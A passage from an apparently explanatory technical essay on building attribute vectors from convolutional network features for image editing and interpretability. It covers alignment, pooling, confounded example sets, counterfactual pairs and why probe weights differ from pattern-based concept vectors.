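In real channels, values change gradually from one position to the next. Each value in a feature map depends on a patch of the photograph, called its receptive field, and neighbouring patches overlap. In VGG-19, the receptive fields are 24 pixels wide in conv3_1, 68 in conv4_1 and 156 in conv5_1, while neighbouring positions are 4, 8 and 16 pixels apart. One moustache can therefore affect several neighbouring positions in the deeper layers.

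Suppose the moustache channel has the values 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at three neighbouring positions. If the moustache moves by one position, the old and new patterns still overlap, with a cosine of 0.67. The cosine falls to 0.17 after a move of two positions and to 0 after three. If such moustaches are spread evenly over 16 positions (with the ends joined to keep the sums simple), the attribute vector has a cosine of 0.41 with each man's true change, which is better than 0.25 but still poor.

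Max-pooling adds some tolerance to shifts, but unevenly. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) gives the example of a row of values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the maximum of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one place, the values are paired differently and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which is a different pattern rather than a shifted copy. Zhang then measured this effect in a VGG network trained on small images. Before the first pooling step, shifting the image shifted the feature maps by exactly the same amount. After it, this held only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further pooling step doubled that multiple.

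Deeper layers depend less on position, but they still depend on it. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, compared the features of images with those of slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies. They computed two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures whether a linear map can recover the spatial information, and the second whether that information keeps the same spatial arrangement. In the early layers of a ResNet-18, the first score was about 0.95 and the second only 0.11. Small movements had preserved the information but moved it to other coordinates, which is the problem with averaging. The second score rose with depth, but only to 0.34 in the deepest layer. In a separate comparison, training on randomly moved copies of the images raised the second score from 0.28 to 0.41.

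These figures come from a different architecture trained on small pictures, so they don't measure how many pixels of error VGG-19 tolerates. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) shows examples from VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. When an object moved down the picture, the pattern in the feature maps moved with it, even in the last convolutional layer, where the pattern was blurred. So a moustache in the wrong place would mostly end up on the wrong coordinates there too.

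### Lining up faces, and everything else

Faces are convenient because software can find the same points on nearly all of them. A landmark detector marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and a program then warps the photograph to bring these points onto chosen positions. The simplest warp is

(x′, y′) = s R(x, y) + t

where R rotates the picture, s scales it and t shifts it. It has only four free numbers (one for the angle, one for the scale and two for the shift), so two matching points, such as the centres of the eyes, are enough to fix it.

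For the comparison with the autoencoder, Upchurch and colleagues aligned the faces in advance, cropped them to 100 by 100 pixels and enlarged the crops to 200 by 200. For the megapixel portraits, they instead used a face alignment tool from the DLIB software library to warp the example faces onto each new photograph, so they did not have to warp the photograph itself.

They wanted the closest possible alignment here because errors are easier to see at high resolution. The grid is also finer. Doubling a photograph's width and height doubles the number of positions in each direction, so the features of faces misplaced by the same fraction of the frame scatter over four times as many positions, which halves the cosine in the idealised example.

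Warping the examples again for each portrait takes time, since the program also has to recompute their features. Chen and colleagues, who used a similar procedure with 200 example faces, needed 1.09 minutes to compute the shift for one image of 448 by 448 pixels. Warping faces, extracting features and searching for similar faces took most of that time.

Warping an image in two dimensions can't turn a profile into a frontal view, so Upchurch and colleagues kept only clear, front-facing portraits in their high-resolution collection. In a less strictly selected set, the mix of left-facing and right-facing heads gave one filled-in face a nose with two tips.

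Shoes, trees and skylines have no such standard landmarks. Pictures from a fixed webcam are already aligned, as long as the camera doesn't move. Gardner and colleagues suggested adding an alignment step to their method or automatically selecting photographs taken from the same viewpoint. Later tools make the first suggestion more practical. *Aligning Across Large Gaps in Time* (2018) proposes aligning outdoor pictures taken far apart in time by comparing features from a convolutional network instead of raw pixels. The paper trains its system on satellite images and tests it on time-lapse pictures taken near the ground. *SpaceJAM* (2024) aligns whole sets of pictures of trains, cats, planes or buses to one another, using features from DINO, a network trained without labels.

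Such tools could supply aligned sets for many more subjects, but they need images of objects whose parts correspond. An ankle boot and a sandal can both have a toe and a heel, but the sandal has no part that corresponds to the boot's shaft.

### What changes if one averages over positions

Alignment would matter much less if the features didn't record positions. Averaging each channel over its whole grid, which is called global average pooling, discards most of this information. In the toy example, the moustache channel then has the value 1/16 for every man with a moustache, wherever the moustache is, and 0 for every man without one. All the individual changes are identical, so the attribute vector has a cosine of 1 with each of them, even without alignment.

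Azulay and Weiss prove that if a channel's response moves with the image, its sum over all positions stays the same, because the shift only rearranges the values. The proof fails once a network skips positions. If a detector responds only when a part is exactly at the centre of its receptive field, and the network keeps every second position, the network detects the part at even pixels and misses it at odd ones. Zhang's row of numbers has the same problem: its average after pooling is 0.5 before the shift and 1 after it. In conv5_1, where one step spans 16 pixels, exact invariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 16 in both directions, or one shift in 256. Blurrier responses make the sum more stable, and in the VGG-16 example the total seemed unaffected by the shift.

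Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, measured the benefit for classification. They shifted ImageNet pictures by up to 50 pixels in each direction and recorded how far accuracy dropped compared with centred pictures. The average drop was 0.09 for a standard VGG-16, which flattens its last feature map, and 0.05 for a version that passed channel averages from several depths to the classifier. A variant that also had average pooling but kept a flattening step still dropped by 0.09, so flattening is probably the cause. Some sensitivity to position remained, and in a small test on handwritten digits it rose and fell with a period equal to the width of the pooling window.

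Averaging each channel does not completely remove information about position either. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small pictures on a black grid and trained a network to identify the occupied cell from its channel averages alone. It was right every time, even with 49 cells. Training can evidently produce channels that respond to particular parts of the frame. Ordinary classifiers have some of these channels too. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, noticed that some VGG feature maps were highly active only along the edges of the picture. If the bearded men sat consistently lower in the frame than the shaven men, a pooled attribute vector could still include a little of that difference.

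The larger problem is that averaging each channel over all positions removes the edit's location. A moustache at position 5, a moustache at position 12 and a sixteenth of a moustache at every position all have the same channel average, so matching that average doesn't make feature inversion put the moustache at position 5.

Gatys and colleagues showed that this kind of summary preserves information about what a picture shows but not its overall arrangement. They multiplied the responses of every pair of channels in VGG-19 at each position and summed the products over all positions. A linear classifier using these sums from the last pooling layer put the right category among its top five guesses for 87.7% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 88.6% for the full network. But when they searched for a new image with the same sums in several layers, the result kept small regions intact and lost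 the overall arrangement. A face edited this way might well have a moustache, but it could be in the wrong place.

One can recover part of the location by comparing the pooled vector with an unpooled feature map. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, take a difference of means and average it over positions, which leaves one weight v_c for each channel c. For a new image with feature map F, they compute

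M(p) = max(0, Σ v_c F_c(p))

at every position p, summing over the channels. High values mark the places where the concept appears, such as a bird's yellow beak. In the toy example, M picks out position 5 for a man with a moustache there. For a clean-shaven man the moustache channel is 0 everywhere, so M is blank, and he is the one who needs the edit. The pooled vector can find a moustache that already exists, but the place for a new one has to come from other features, such as the mouth, which is what Chen and colleagues trained their network to use.

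## Why must the two sets match in everything but the attribute?

Spatial alignment puts the moustaches at the same coordinates, but it doesn't match the men's ages. If the men with beards are older on average than the men without, the difference of means partly reflects age.

### How an uneven mix gets into the vector

The amount of ageing follows from a simple assumption about features. Suppose that every attribute adds its own fixed vector:

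φ(x) = c + a_beard v_beard + a_old v_old + … + e

Each a is 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, c is a constant, and e covers whatever is peculiar to that photograph. Sonthalia and colleagues call such features additively linear, because changing one attribute always shifts them by the same vector, whatever else the image shows. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) starts from the requirement that changing one concept leaves the predictions for the others unchanged, and derives both this sum and the fact that the vectors are at right angles. Both properties are idealisations, but they make the calculation easy.

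Averaging over a set of images turns each a into the share of images that have the attribute. For beards, the share is 1 in the target set and 0 in the source set. For any other attribute j, call the shares p_j and q_j. Subtracting the two averages removes c and leaves

w = v_beard + Σ (p_j − q_j) v_j

plus a random error from the e terms, which comes up again below. An attribute drops out whenever it is equally common in both sets. It makes no difference whether that means 10% of the images or 90%.

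Suppose that 80% of the bearded men are old, but only 30% of the beardless men are. The attribute vector w is then v_beard + 0.5 v_old. If v_beard and v_old have length 1 and are at right angles, the angle between w and v_beard is arctan(0.5), or about 27 degrees, and its cosine is 0.89. An edit with α = 1 adds a full beard and half of the change from young to old. A smaller α weakens both changes in the same proportion, and adding a thousand photographs with the same mix does not change the 0.5.

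The correlation between beards and age also distorts a vector for age. If the collection has equally many bearded and beardless men, 73% of the old men have beards and 22% of the young ones do, so the age vector includes about half of the change from beardless to bearded. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows a similar error in ACE, an existing method that edits images to change a classifier's decision. When ACE turned young women into old ones, some of them got dark patches on their chins, because beards and age were correlated among the men. ACE doesn't use a difference of means, so the same correlation can evidently affect edits made by other methods.

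The tilt depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as on the shares. If ageing changes the features twice as much as a beard does, the same shares tilt w by 45 degrees. Small mismatches also add up. Ten unrelated attributes with vectors as long as the beard's, each only 10 percentage points more common in one set, together tilt w by 18 degrees. The same mismatch therefore tilts w more when the target attribute changes the features only slightly.

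*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) reports this problem with smiles. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled for 40 attributes. Women in the collection smile more often than men, so by White's counts men made up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the others. The smile vector therefore contained about −0.13 of the vector for "male". If the two vectors were equally long, this would tilt the smile vector by only 7 degrees. But when White subtracted the smile vector to remove smiles, the faces also became visibly more masculine, presumably because gender changes the features much more than a smile does. White used generative models rather than a classifier, but the arithmetic is the same.

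In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in classifiers. They trained a VGG16 and a ResNet18 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, then computed a pattern-based concept activation vector for every labelled attribute from the last convolutional layer. For yes-or-no labels, these vectors point the same way as the difference of means. The vectors for high cheekbones, smiles and open mouths, which often occur together, pointed in similar directions, while those for moustaches and makeup, which rarely occur together, pointed in opposing directions. In a separate test with a generative model, adding the vector for "necktie" also gave people moustaches and eyeglasses. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports an edit along a single direction that changed hair colour, gender and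 makeup at once.

Some of this overlap may come from the classifiers rather than the example images. Erogullari and colleagues' classifiers were also trained on CelebA, so they may encode neckties and moustaches partly in the same channels. Even matched sets would then give overlapping vectors. Balancing the sets can test for this, because any overlap that remains comes from the classifiers.

### Balancing the sets

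White balanced the sets by copying images. In CelebA, 75% of the smiling faces have open mouths, compared with 23% of the others, so a plain smile vector also includes about half of the change from a closed mouth to an open one. Including each closed-mouth smiling face three times makes the two kinds of smile equally common, and similar copying balances the unsmiling faces. The result is the same as computing the smile vector separately for open and closed mouths and averaging the two. This gave White separate vectors for smiling and for opening the mouth, which could be applied in different amounts. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balances both smiles and gender in this way before computing vectors for other face attributes.

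Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so ten attributes make 1,024 groups. The 13,143 photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild would average about 13 per group, and many groups would be empty. A generative model can produce extra faces, but *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) warns that this can take a great deal of computation. The generator reproduces the imbalance of its training photographs, so getting enough examples of a rare combination takes many attempts.

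Balancing also requires a label for every attribute that might differ. White tried to sharpen blurry pictures by subtracting a vector based on CelebA's "blurry" label, but the pictures also became brighter. CelebA's labellers had apparently been more likely to call dark images blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White couldn't balance it. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022), which computes balanced vectors for altering profile photographs, explicitly assumes that no unlabelled attribute is systematically correlated with the attribute being altered.

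It isn't always clear which other attributes the two sets should match on. An open mouth is arguably part of many smiles. Grey hair and wrinkles are most of what makes a face look old, so if a researcher balanced the sets on both, the resulting ageing vector would barely make faces look older. Which attributes to balance depends on what the edit is supposed to do, which can't be determined from the photographs.

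### How many photographs?

Two sets drawn from perfectly balanced groups still differ by accident. One may happen to include more striped collars. Let σ² be the variance of a feature across the photographs in a set, averaged over all d coordinates. The mean of K independent photographs has a variance of σ²/K in each coordinate. Subtracting two such means doubles it to 2σ²/K, and summing over the coordinates gives the expected squared length of the error in w:

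E‖error‖² = 2dσ²/K

The coordinates don't have to be independent of each other for this to hold, only the photographs.

With K = 1, the formula gives the expected squared distance between the features of two strangers. The typical error is therefore that distance divided by √K. Suppose, for illustration, that the distance between strangers is three times the length of v_beard. The table shows how far w is typically tilted, first with matched sets and then with the 80% and 30% shares of old men.

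| Photographs per set | Length of the error, relative to v_beard | Tilt with matched sets | Tilt with 80% and 30% old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 72° | 72° |
| 10 | 0.95 | 43° | 47° |
| 100 | 0.30 | 17° | 30° |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 4° | 27° |

With ten photographs per set, the accidental differences between the men are about as large as the difference the beard makes. With 2,000 per set, they hardly matter, but the mismatch in age remains just as large. Halving the random error takes four times as many photographs. Balancing the sets by copying images also makes the random error somewhat larger than the number of images suggests, because copies add no new information. If 75 smiling faces have open mouths and 25 have closed ones, copying the closed-mouth images until there are 75 of each gives an average only as precise as one from 75 different photographs.

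When Upchurch and colleagues filled in the middle of a face using too few examples (a small K), the new nose, eyes and cheeks didn't match the age and skin tone of the rest of the face.

A researcher can measure the random error without knowing the true direction by computing the vector separately from two halves of the images and taking the cosine between the results. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, include this check in their tests of concept vectors in four ImageNet classifiers. They repeat it with increasingly large subsets, expecting the cosine to approach 1. However, the check can't detect a mismatch between the two image sets. If 80% of the bearded men are old in both halves, both vectors include the same portion of the ageing direction, so the cosine between them is still high.

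### Why not use every photograph?

K should not always be as large as the collection allows. When Upchurch and colleagues made it too large, one of the filled-in faces got the two-tipped nose mentioned earlier, because some of the examples faced left and others right.

Uneven sets can't explain this. Every face in the target set had a blanked-out copy of itself in the source set, so the two sets had exactly the same mix of poses, and the sum over (p_j − q_j) was zero. What failed was the assumption that an attribute adds the same vector to every image. Restoring a missing nose adds one pattern to a face turned left and another to a face turned right. If the changes differ between groups, the difference of means for matched sets is

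w = Σ r_g v_g

where r_g is the share of group g and v_g is the change that is right for that group. With half of the faces turned each way, the vector contains half of each nose tip. As with the scattered moustaches, a larger α strengthens both.

Other mixtures are harder to spot. If old men's beards are grey and a third of each set is old, every edited man gets a beard that is one-third grey. This would look slightly wrong on a young man, but no feature would appear twice.

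This also explains Upchurch and colleagues' second requirement, that both sets resemble the photograph to be edited. In their experience, a vector from one group of people doesn't work on every other group, as it would if attributes simply added up. They warn that a vector from people of a different race would give an unconvincing result.

They compromise by choosing a new pair of sets for each photograph. They start with large collections of images with and without the attribute, and keep only the K images in each that are nearest to the photograph. If the images have labels, the nearest are those that share the most labels with the photograph, such as gender, race, age and hair colour. If there are no labels, or if images tie, they use the cosine between feature vectors. The attribute vector is the difference between the means of the two selected groups. They used K = 100 for the face edits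 and for the filled-in pictures.

The selection helps in three ways. The examples need roughly the same change as the photograph, so it makes sense to average them. They differ less from one another, which lowers σ² and partly makes up for the smaller K. Both groups resemble the same man, so they tend to resemble each other. For example, suppose the photograph shows a young man and the collection has 500 bearded and 500 beardless men, with the same shares of old men as before. The collection then contains 100 young men with beards and 350 without, so both groups can consist entirely of young men and age cancels out.

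With a smaller collection, the selection can make the mismatch worse. Among 200 bearded men, only 40 are young, so the other 60 places go to old men. The beardless group still has enough young men to fill every place. The difference in the share of old men is now 60 percentage points, up from 50 without selection. Reducing K to 40 would avoid this but make the vector noisier.

Choosing by features may also make w shorter than it should be, because the bearded men whose features are closest to those of a clean-shaven man will tend to have the faintest beards. Upchurch and colleagues don't discuss this. Their evidence on K is one figure of filled-in faces at several settings, and they say they picked a value that worked well for a variety of images and tasks.

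### What pairing changes

It is tempting to think that one could do better by pairing each bearded man with the beardless man most like him and averaging the differences. But if every image belongs to exactly one pair, the pairing makes no difference to the average. For features t_1 to t_K and s_1 to s_K, and any way π of assigning one set to the other,

(1/K) Σ (t_i − s_π(i)) = (1/K) Σ t_i − (1/K) Σ s_i

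because each s appears exactly once on the left, whatever the order.

The small example from the beginning shows this. The shaven men were at (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), and the bearded men at (4, 3), (5, 5) and (6, 4), where the first number rises with facial hair and the second with age. Pairing them in the order given makes all three differences (3, 1). Pairing the first bearded man with the third shaven man, the second with the first and the third with the second gives (1, 0), (4, 3) and (4, 0). The average is (3, 1) both times, which includes an unwanted unit of ageing. Even the one-to-one matching that Sonthalia and colleagues use to compare individual differences can't remove a mismatch from the mean. A program can remove it only by leaving some images out, using some more than once or getting new ones.

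Counterfactual pairs help by changing which images are compared. If each shaven man in the example is photographed again with a beard and no other change, the two sets match in age and in every unlabeled feature, such as collars and lighting. The term e is the same in both photographs of a pair, so it cancels, which also removes the noise from comparing different people. If attributes were exactly additive, one pair would be enough to find the direction.

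Using more than one pair is still useful because it shows whether the change is the same for everyone. If all the differences are close to (3, 0), a single vector describes the change well. If half are (3, 0) and half are (1, 2), the average (2, 1) matches neither group. Unpaired sets can't show this, since differences between strangers combine the beard's effect with everything else that varies between them. In the first pairing above, the differences were identical, but all had the wrong value for age.

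### Pairs made by masks and filters

The simplest way to get a true pair is to have a program make the second image from the first, as Upchurch and colleagues did when they blanked out parts of complete pictures. They compared the blanked copies with the picture to be repaired, using features from VGG-19's last pooling layer, and kept the pairs containing the 100 closest copies. This required no labels, and attributes such as eye colour couldn't have been labelled in a picture with the eyes missing. Because labels weren't needed, the faces could include women as well as men, unlike in the comparison with the autoencoder.

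White did something similar for blur after the label had failed, running a large set of training images through a blur filter and subtracting the mean of the originals from the mean of the blurred copies. Subtracting the resulting vector sharpened the model's output without brightening it, because the blurred copies were as bright as the originals.

Both methods depend on a change that a program can calculate. A program can easily erase a rectangle or blur a picture, but there is no such formula for adding a beard.

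### Pairs from a driving simulator

In a simulator, however, a program can add a pedestrian to a street and leave every other object where it is. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, published in March 2026, does this with CARLA, an open driving simulator. The study examines vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, rather than plain classifiers. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into features, a projector converts the features, and a language model processes them together with the question. The study covers five models, one in two versions, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

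The images vary four concepts, each in two ways:

- presence: a pedestrian or a traffic barrel is there or not
- count: there are zero to four pedestrians or barrels
- spatial relationship: a truck's left or right indicator is on, or a pedestrian is walking on the left or right side of the road
- orientation: a pedestrian or a bicycle is heading left or right

The experimenters rendered 500 images for every state of every concept at each distance, from 5 to 50 metres, on several maps and in several kinds of weather. They then trained linear probes at every layer to tell the states apart, and tested them on a map not used in training. These probes were trained classifiers, not differences of means, but matched images protect both methods from the same errors. The experimenters averaged the features over all positions before giving them to the probes. For spatial relationships and orientation,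 they also tried averaging the left and right parts of the image separately.

Presence was the easiest concept. The probes were almost perfect up to 20 metres from the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoder onwards, but did worse at greater distances. A pedestrian 30 metres away is only 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image. Counting was the next easiest. In one model, Ovis2.5, accuracy for pedestrians at 10 metres rose from 68% to 88% within four layers in the middle of the language model, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100.

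The results for the truck's indicators depended heavily on the averaging. Probes found almost nothing in the vision encoder with one average for the whole image, but reached about 85% accuracy in Ovis2.5 at 5 metres with separate averages for left and right. The encoder evidently represented a lit indicator and its place in the frame, but had no single direction for "left indicator". Such a direction appeared in the middle layers of the language model, where accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at short distances. No layer of any model had a reliable direction for which way a pedestrian was walking.

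The experimenters ran three further tests to check whether the probes had found the concepts themselves or something peculiar to the renderings. First, they compared the probes' weight vectors. Those for the two versions of a concept were usually more alike than those for different concepts, though for orientation the cosine was at most 0.20. Second, they added the vectors to the models' activations. Ovis2.5 then described a picture of a person crossing a country road without mentioning the person. It still described the red barn and the cornfields, but it called a stop sign a yield sign. Third, they tried the probes on real street photographs with pedestrians about 5 metres away. Depending on the model, the probes were right about presence in 82% to 98% of 168 photographs, and about the count in 62% to 90% of 52.

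Sometimes a probe found the answer in the last layer and the model still got the question wrong. With the indicators at 5 metres, InternVL3.5 answered barely better than chance, while a probe on the same activations was almost perfect. The study calls this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which the probe can't find the information either.

Rendered pairs give the cleanest available evidence that a direction represents the intended change, because the probe cannot rely on differences in weather or scenery. They are less useful for showing how general the direction is. In InternVL3.5, the vectors for "a pedestrian is present" and "a barrel is present" had little in common. The study suggests that this model represents which object is present rather than presence in general. Only the object differed within each pair, but "presence" was too broad a name for that change.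 CARLA's textures and materials are also simpler than real ones, and the study tested only two of the four concepts on photographs. It names the difficulty of making matched images in large numbers as its main limitation.

### Pairs from image editors

Image editors that follow written instructions can now make changes that filters could not, such as adding a beard. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used such an editor to compute vectors for eight concepts, including emotion, age, cleanness and size. For each concept, they generated 100 neutral pictures and edited each one twice, for example once to make a person happier and once to make them sadder. They instructed the editor to keep the subject, pose, framing and background the same. They then averaged each edited picture's features over all positions and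 took the average difference between the two versions as the vector.

Some edits were less reliable than others, so Zeng and colleagues used other editing models for size, depth and left–right position. They inspected every pair and redid the failures, which were fewer than 5%. They then added the vectors to three models that generate both images and text, and used another model to judge whether the new pictures showed more of the concept. Averaged over concepts and strengths, the vectors from images succeeded 83% of the time in one model, but only 44% and 43% in the other two. Left–right position mostly failed. The judging model scored only the concept, so a vector that also changed someone's clothes could still get the top score. The starting pictures were also generated, so it is unclear how well the procedure works on ordinary photographs.

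Others do edit photographs, though for different purposes. Astolfi and colleagues had an image model remove concepts from ImageNet pictures to see whether explanations based on concept vectors would change as they should. In one picture of a golf ball, the model removed the grass, the plastic and the roundness in turn. Removing the grass is a fair test, but a golf ball that isn't round differs from the original in more than one respect. For the vectors themselves, they compared real photographs with pictures generated from scratch, and noted that one generator tended to repeat certain styles. If all the target images share a style and the source images don't, the style enters the vector at full strength.

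The same applies to edited pairs. If an editor slightly smooths the skin whenever it adds a beard, and the beardless pictures are untouched originals, then 100% of the target set has smoothed skin and 0% of the source set does, a larger gap than the one for age in the first example. Editing both versions, as Zeng and colleagues do, cancels out the changes the editor makes to every picture.

Editors also make less predictable changes. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) tested two earlier text-driven methods. One could succeed or fail depending on small changes in wording, and the other often altered the background and unrelated attributes. Newer editors are better, but their edits still need checking. *SafetyPairs* (2025) turns unsafe photographs into safe ones with as little change as possible. It checks each edit by having a model answer questions about the image, and people then review the images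 that pass. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses two recent editors, FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, for tasks such as replacing seagulls with pigeons. Because these editors can also distort the whole image slightly, it first warps the edited picture back onto the original, then measures whether the changes stay inside the outline of the birds.

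Such a distortion brings back the spatial alignment problem within a single pair. If everything moves by a few pixels between the two images, subtracting their flattened feature maps leaves a faint double outline around every object. Averaging over positions removes most of this effect.

An unintended change matters more the more often it occurs. If 5 edits in 100 also turn a man into a woman, gender enters the vector with a weight of only 0.05, and anyone looking through the pairs will notice the five. But if the editor was trained on photographs in which old people often wear glasses, it might add glasses to a third of the people it ages, and glasses would then enter the vector with a weight of about a third. Each of those pictures would look natural, so finding the problem requires counting the glasses in both sets.

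## Can a trained probe make up for poorly matched images?

A difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets, intended or not. A linear probe trained to tell the sets apart might do better, since training can lower the weight of a feature that doesn't help. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, made such probes the other common way to find a direction, which they called a concept activation vector (CAV).

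To get a concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes, a researcher collects striped pictures and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and flattens the feature maps of one layer into a vector φ(x) for each picture x. A linear classifier then learns weights v and a constant b so that v · φ(x) + b is above zero for the striped pictures and below zero for the others. The CAV is v, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

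Random pictures are easy to get, but they make a poorly matched source set. Many pictures of striped things show zebras on grassland or shirts on people, which are less common in a random set. Kim and colleagues saw the effect of such associations when they sorted striped pictures by their cosine with a CAV for "CEO". The three closest all showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO examples. They suggest using this kind of sorting to reveal biases in a set of examples. In a vector meant for editing, though, the pinstripes would be as unwelcome as the added age in the beard vector.

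### Why the best weights point elsewhere

The weights that best detect a beard are generally not the change that a beard makes. Suppose that growing a beard raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Both coordinates also rise when a face is in shadow. Each has a variance of 1 within each set, and the correlation between them is 0.8, which gives the covariance matrix

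Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

If this noise follows a normal distribution and is the same in both sets, the best linear classifier has the weights

v = Σ⁻¹ (target mean − source mean)

The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so v points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the beard direction.

The second coordinate contains no information about beards but a good deal about shadow, so subtracting 0.8 times its value from the first coordinate removes much of the shadow's effect. The two groups' average scores stay 1 apart, while the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6. With a threshold halfway between the averages, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. But adding (1, −0.8) to a man's features would give him a beard and also remove the shadow from his face.

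The same mechanism can reduce the effect of a mismatch. In the earlier sets, 80% of the bearded men and 30% of the beardless men are old. If a beard adds 1 to the first coordinate and old age adds 1 to the second, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each, the difference of means is (1, 0.5), which is tilted 27 degrees from the beard direction. Age also varies within each set, which adds 0.185 to the average variance of the second coordinate. The formula therefore gives weights along (1, 0.16), which reduces the tilt to 9 degrees.

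The two methods give different results here only because the sets include exceptions, such as young men with beards. If every bearded man were old and every beardless man young, age would not vary within either set, and both methods would give (1, 1). The example is also easier than it could be because the two changes are at right angles. If they overlapped, the weights could turn away from the age direction and past the beard direction, as they did with the shadow.

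### Turning the regression around

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call a probe's weight vector a filter and propose using a pattern instead. A filter predicts an image's label from its features, whereas a pattern predicts each feature from the label. If t is the label, the pattern-based CAV is

h = cov(φ, t) / var(t)

With two labels, the pattern h points along D, the difference between the two groups' mean features, which is the attribute vector that Upchurch and colleagues had used for editing. Let t be 1 for the share p of images that show the concept and 0 for the rest. The first group's mean lies (1 − p)D from the overall mean, and the second group's lies −pD from it. The covariance of the features with t is therefore p(1 − p)D. Dividing by the variance of t, which is p(1 − p), gives h = D. If the labels are 1 and −1, h is half as long but points the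 same way.

Pahde and colleagues first compared filters and patterns on simulated points in two dimensions, where the concept shifted points by (1, 0). In one test, they added noise at an angle to that shift. When the angle is 45 degrees and the background variance is 0.125, their formula for the best weights gives (1, −0.8), the same as in the shadow example, while the pattern stays at (1, 0).

In another test, they multiplied the first coordinate by 1,000. The pattern grows by the same factor, as it should. But in plain logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the first weight shrinks by that factor, because a smaller weight now produces the same score. Weights of (1, −0.8) would become (0.001, −0.8), which points almost entirely along the coordinate unrelated to the concept. Rescaling the features before training helps, but in real networks the probes still did worse than the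 patterns.

To get a true direction for comparison in those networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts they could add or remove: a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and a body part in computer-drawn birds. They made each image with and without the concept (a counterfactual pair) and subtracted one set of features from the other. They scored each CAV by its average cosine with the individual differences. In VGG16, the pattern scored higher than the weights of a support vector machine (a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups) at all 13 convolutional layers for all three concepts, although the support vector machine was better at separating the images.

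Pahde and colleagues also tested the vectors by using them to repair classifiers. The timestamp appeared on 1% of the melanoma photographs and no others. The extra brightness appeared in 20% of the X-rays from one age group. The networks had therefore learned to use both as shortcuts. They then trained the networks further, penalizing any change in the output along the CAV, and measured accuracy after adding the timestamp or the brightness to every test image.

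| Network | Test images | Before repair | Repaired with the best filter | Repaired with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Hand X-rays | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| VGG16 | Skin lesions | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet18 | Hand X-rays | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| ResNet18 | Skin lesions | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Hand X-rays | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Skin lesions | 55% | 55% | 61% |

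The pattern did better in five of the six cases, even though each row compares it with the best of four kinds of filter. But repairing with the pattern sometimes lowered accuracy on images without the timestamp or the extra brightness. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 84% to 76% on skin photographs, and EfficientNet-B0's from 79% to 74% on hand X-rays. With sticking plasters, which occur naturally in some of the skin photographs, accuracy was similar for all the vectors.

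These experiments provide better evidence about noise than about mismatched sets. The experimenters decided which images got a timestamp, so the melanomas with one should otherwise resemble the melanomas without. A difference of means should therefore pick up little besides the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues themselves say that a trained probe may be the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

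### When the concept comes with the class

In real data, unwanted cues usually occur alongside other features. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares several ways of removing such cues from classifiers. In one example, a smile detector trained on celebrity photographs learned to rely on a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling faces.

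Suppose half the faces smile, and the watermark is bold on 90% of the smiling faces and 10% of the others. Then 90% of the faces with a bold watermark smile, compared with 10% of those with a faint one. The pattern for "bold watermark" therefore contains 80% of the change from unsmiling to smiling, and a repair based on it would also train the detector to ignore smiles.

Delzer and Bender therefore want all the images for a pattern to come from one class. If every face smiles, the smile cancels out and the watermark remains. They generally ask the same of the images used to train a probe, so a probe still needs matched sets, at least for the property that the classifier is supposed to recognise. Any other difference between the two groups of smiling faces stays in the vector.

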